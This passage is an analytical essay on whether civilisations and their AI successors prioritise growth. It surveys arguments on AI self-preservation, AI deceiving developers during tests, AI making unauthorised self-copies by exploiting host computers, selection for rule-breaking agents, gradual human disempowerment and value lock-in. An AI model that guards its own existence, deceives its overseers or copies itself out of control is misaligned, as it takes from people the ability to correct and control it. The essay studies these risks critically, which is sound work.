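They say that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in theory meet every crisis in time and last forever, while one with β above 2 faces a definite end. The threshold of 2 seems to depend on the population growing by the same amount between one crisis and the next. If it grew by the same factor each time, the intervals between crises would add up to a finite time even with β at 1.2.

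Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) point out in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that generalising from cities to civilisations is a larger step. Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá fell, but neighbouring or later states took over much of what they had built. The eastern Roman Empire prospered after the western one collapsed. Cities don't all follow the same pattern either, since β for crime averages 0.87 in India but is above 1 in the United States. Governments can also learn from places that reach a crisis earlier.

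Jackson and Criado-Perez claim only that continued growth has a non-negligible probability, not that it is likely. Even so, this weakens burnout as an explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations, because a few that kept growing could fill the galaxy. Their argument does not settle whether burnout is a danger for humanity.

Even if the mechanism is real, burnout need not be an existential catastrophe. Wong and Bartlett expect some survivors, who might build cities again and repeat the cycle. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that populations sometimes survive a collapse in smaller numbers.

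### How little the silence can confirm

The absence of visible civilisations fits nearly every view in this debate. Intelligent life may be extremely rare. Growth-first civilisations may collapse, or advanced ones may lose interest in expanding. Efficient civilisations would also be hard to see, because civilisations are visible from afar largely through the energy they waste. Even Hanson's colonisation race could leave no civilisations visible to us, since his colonists leave empty regions behind them.

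Suppose someone gives 50% credence to intelligent life being too rare for us to see any, 10% to fast growth always ending in collapse, and 40% to neither. The first two guarantee silence, and the third leaves a one-in-ten chance of it. After observing silence, they should raise their credence in collapse from 10% to about 16%. Their credence in rarity rises to 78%, so rarity remains five times as likely as collapse.

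Haqq-Misra and Baum think the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity needs to stop growing exponentially to avoid collapse, but they list reasons why it may not have to. The limit to growth might lie beyond a single planet, or humanity might succeed where others failed. Ćirković describes the absence of empires as "weak probabilistic support" for city-states, though in his conclusion he calls the rarity of expanding civilisations the most plausible explanation.

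We could learn more from more specific observations. Hanson's model predicts a wall of colonisation at some distance from us, and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth. Astronomers can also search other galaxies for civilisations that use most of their stars' light. Ćirković reports that early searches found none. This is evidence that wasteful galactic empires are not common, but it doesn't show whether civilisations collapsed, stayed home or never arose.

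## Whether artificial successors would inherit the priority given to growth

A civilisation's priorities can also change from within, for instance if artificial minds take over the work of running it. A successor inherits a priority if it has that priority because earlier people or institutions did, and would have a different one if theirs had been different. An AI that gathers resources only because they help with almost any goal has not inherited the priority on growth, even if it behaves the same way.

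Artificial successors could inherit a priority on growth in four ways. Designers could train it into them. Markets could favour AI systems that earn money and spread. Companies and governments could keep pursuing growth after people lose influence over them. Or someone could make today's values permanent. Preventing one of these would not prevent the others.

What survives also matters, because the successor, humanity and the things humanity values could have different fates. In Bostrom's economy of unconscious minds, only the successor survives. If AI systems kept people comfortable but made every important decision, humanity would survive without controlling its future. If people died out but left behind minds that cared about friendship and art, much of what humanity values might survive. People could reasonably disagree about whether that last outcome is an existential catastrophe.

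### What designers ask for

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) predicts that companies will move from giving AI systems narrow instructions, such as improving a page layout, to open-ended ones, such as finding new ways to make money. Some companies might also replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". AI systems would inherit a priority on growth in this way only if designers trained them to want growth, the systems kept wanting it in new situations, and whoever built the next generation trained it to want growth too.

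It is doubtful that AI systems would put economic growth first just because companies use them to make money. An AI that runs a marketing campaign tries to raise one company's sales, which may come at a rival's expense, and need not aim to grow the whole economy. Designers can also give AI systems other goals. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for AI because engineers have a different kind of responsibility for what they build than people have for what evolves. On this view, if AI systems put growth before safety, it is because somebody chose or allowed it.

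However, designers may not get what they ask for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an AI does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A laboratory that runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. If customers then use the AI for 100 million tasks, they should expect about 100.

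### Self-preservation without inheritance

An AI might seek resources even if nobody trained it to value growth. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would adopt many of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

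The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Quillette article, replies that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. An AI might understand that it cannot finish a task if someone switches it off, and still do nothing to prevent the shutdown. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that AI systems will behave like living things. Natural selection shaped human goals to serve reproduction, whereas engineers built AI.

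If an AI did guard its own existence, it would want safety for itself, but not necessarily for people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends money to prevent anything that would end human civilisation. An AI that cared only about itself would try to prevent a nuclear war that might destroy its data centres. Once it could manage without human workers, it would have no selfish reason to prevent an engineered pandemic. It might see people as a danger, since they could switch it off. As such an AI grew richer, it could become safer while humanity became less safe.

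An AI that expected to run indefinitely might be more patient than people, who have a reason to discount the future because they expect to die. Patience can matter a great deal, as it does for the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. But an AI's patience would protect humanity only if the AI valued people. An AI model that expects its developer to replace it within a year has a very short future to plan for, unless it cares about what happens after it is gone.

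### Markets as natural selection

Hendrycks argues that competition could give AI systems selfish traits even if most designers tried to prevent it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies want different AI systems for different jobs, new models reuse the data, designs and training methods of old ones even when developers train them from scratch, and customers adopt some models much more than others.

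Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off. For example, a company will find it harder to abandon an AI built into its daily operations than one it has kept separate.

If 1% of AI agents broke rules when they benefited from it, and companies copied them 10% more often than honest agents in each generation, the rule-breakers would make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. That would take 16 years if a generation lasted four months, but only seven weeks if it lasted a day. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short once AI systems develop their successors.

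This process spreads competitiveness, which is not the same as growth. An AI can win business by producing more or by taking customers from a rival. Hendrycks himself warns that AI systems could waste resources on arms races with one another. An economy full of successful competitors might therefore grow slowly.

His argument also requires competition to overpower safety measures, and he thinks the history of AI supports this. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, which made them more capable but harder to understand.

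Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Breeders select the traits they want instead of leaving blind selection to favour whatever survives. Boudry and Friederich think AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to copy, change and release.

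In the example above, the rule-breakers would decline if developers caught and rejected more than about 9% of them in each generation and rejected no honest agents. But Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated AI need not be safe. An army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. A company could likewise breed AI to maximise revenue, so domestication would not stop AI from inheriting a priority on growth if its breeders wanted it to.

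Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always erodes safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. AI also differs because nobody could learn from an extinction the way airlines learned from crashes.

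A selfish AI might also deceive its breeders by behaving well during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that this can't explain how AI becomes selfish, because the AI would already have to be selfish to deceive them. That is a good objection to a purely evolutionary account, but the first deceptive AI could arise by accident in training, and selection could then spread the trait.

The argument continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where AI systems evolve in an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the study highlights evolution's tendency to produce selfish actors, which is a danger even if AI does not become more intelligent than people. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he published a commentary in reply, arguing that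 the study overstated how close the danger is.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution. For natural selection to begin, the copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and avoid deletion. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing outside human control would be dangerous.

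Even then, selection might not determine AI systems' goals. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to trial and error. In that case, whether they kept pursuing growth would depend on the values they already had.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions could pass on the priority given to growth even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work, companies and governments could continue to grow without keeping people healthy, educated or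 content.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster, and countries would face similar pressure from rivals. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can more easily ignore ordinary citizens while buying the loyalty of elites and the army.

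People might hardly notice at first that they were losing their share of economic power, because they would still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 50 years their income is 2.7 times as high, but it is only about 2% of the total.

Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people then struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land in the example rose as fast as the whole economy, people's income would buy only about a forty-fourth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, even if the economy kept growing.

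This would undermine the main argument that growth leads to safety, which is that people buy more safety as they get richer. If people received only 2% of all income and spent a tenth of that on safety, their safety spending would be 0.2% of what the economy produced. The rest of the economy would protect them only if whoever controlled it wanted to.

Governments could tax AI companies and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against such taxes. Culture may not correct the problem either. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but that limit would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves.

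The argument has three main premises: AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, people's influence depends largely on being needed, and people will fail to coordinate in time to keep control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power, but a temporary interruption would only postpone the problem.

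The second premise may be weaker. Retired people keep their votes and pensions even though employers no longer need them, so law and custom can protect people without economic power. But retired people live in societies that still need workers, including their own children, so their position does not show what would happen if governments needed nobody.

### Whether values could become permanent

Training, markets and institutions might preserve a priority for generations, but not necessarily for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could make it possible to preserve one for that long. An institution would need to keep a precise record of its goals, use AI to carry them out, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

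Past regimes have ended because of foreign intervention, the deaths of their leaders and social changes that favoured new values. A worldwide regime run by AI would have no foreign enemies, and its leaders need not die. It could also use AI to suppress opposition.

Digital records are easy to preserve. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of an instruction, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the regime always follows the majority, it will make a mistake about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, it will make one about once in 100,000 checks. Extra copies protect against random errors, but not against someone who deliberately changes every copy.

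The formula for humanity's chance of survival also applies to goals. For a goal to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of changing would still have to average less than about one in 14,000 per century.

The interpretation of a goal can change even if its wording stays the same. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, which change as people learn. If an AI's values worked the same way, they might change too. A regime could keep an unchanged copy of the original AI and consult it about new cases, but that copy might not understand a world very different from the one it knew.

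*What is lock-in?* reports Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in, which requires a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, that is run by AGI and whose values do not change. Karnofsky, who has argued that this century could shape the very long-term future, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy" and that no detailed technical report supports it.

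William MacAskill makes a broader argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), against the objection that the effects of anything we do to improve the future, apart from preventing extinction, will eventually fade. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists several developments that could make today's choices last, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. He thinks we are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but says he is not very confident.

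None of this favours growth in particular, because a regime could lock in caution as easily as expansion. It also could not grow exponentially for ever, because of the physical limits Karnofsky described. To pursue growth for a million years, a regime would have to survive that long, so it would first have to make the world very safe, at least for itself.

### What experiments on language models show

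Researchers have begun to measure how patient AI models are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how heavily language models and people discount delayed rewards. The discount rate, k, was below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. Such studies usually treat k as a daily rate and value a reward delayed by D days at

1 ÷ (1 + kD)

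of an immediate one. On that formula, people would value a reward a year away at about 17% of an immediate one. The models discounted three to eight times less, so they would value it at about 39–63%. But they would value a reward a century away at less than 2%, so even the more patient models would give the distant future very little weight.

Asking the models to reason step by step also changed their answers. A model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) favoured the present more, while one with eight billion became more patient. With no deadline, the smaller model gave stable answers when researchers changed the order of the options, but it failed to reason coherently when they set a deadline.

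The study also compared 29 other models. Only leading commercial models reached 95–100% coherence, and the smaller Claude models among them did so with a simple either-or rule that broke down at longer horizons. An AI's stated patience is therefore weak evidence of a stable priority. It also doesn't measure caution, because a patient agent might still accept a large risk for a large gain.

Other experiments test whether one model can pass a trait to another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those lists. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite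 animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in an open model from Qwen, and other researchers have found it in one of Google's Gemma models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched base models, which are the models developers start from before further training.

A preference might spread within a family of related models through data that looks harmless, and checking the data for explicit mentions of the preference would not catch it. But starting from a different base model would probably stop the spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning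 works.

Traits can also spread openly. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and later models were trained on those posts. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, imitate Sydney, so this kind of transmission does not require a shared base model. But companies noticed the personality and now usually train their models to avoid it, which fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding.

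An obsession with cats is very different from a goal that guides a civilisation. To show that AI systems inherit a priority on growth, researchers would have to give a model real control over resources and make it choose between faster growth and a lower risk of disaster. They would then have to find the same choice in later models built from different base models, and show that the choice changed when the original designers wanted something else.
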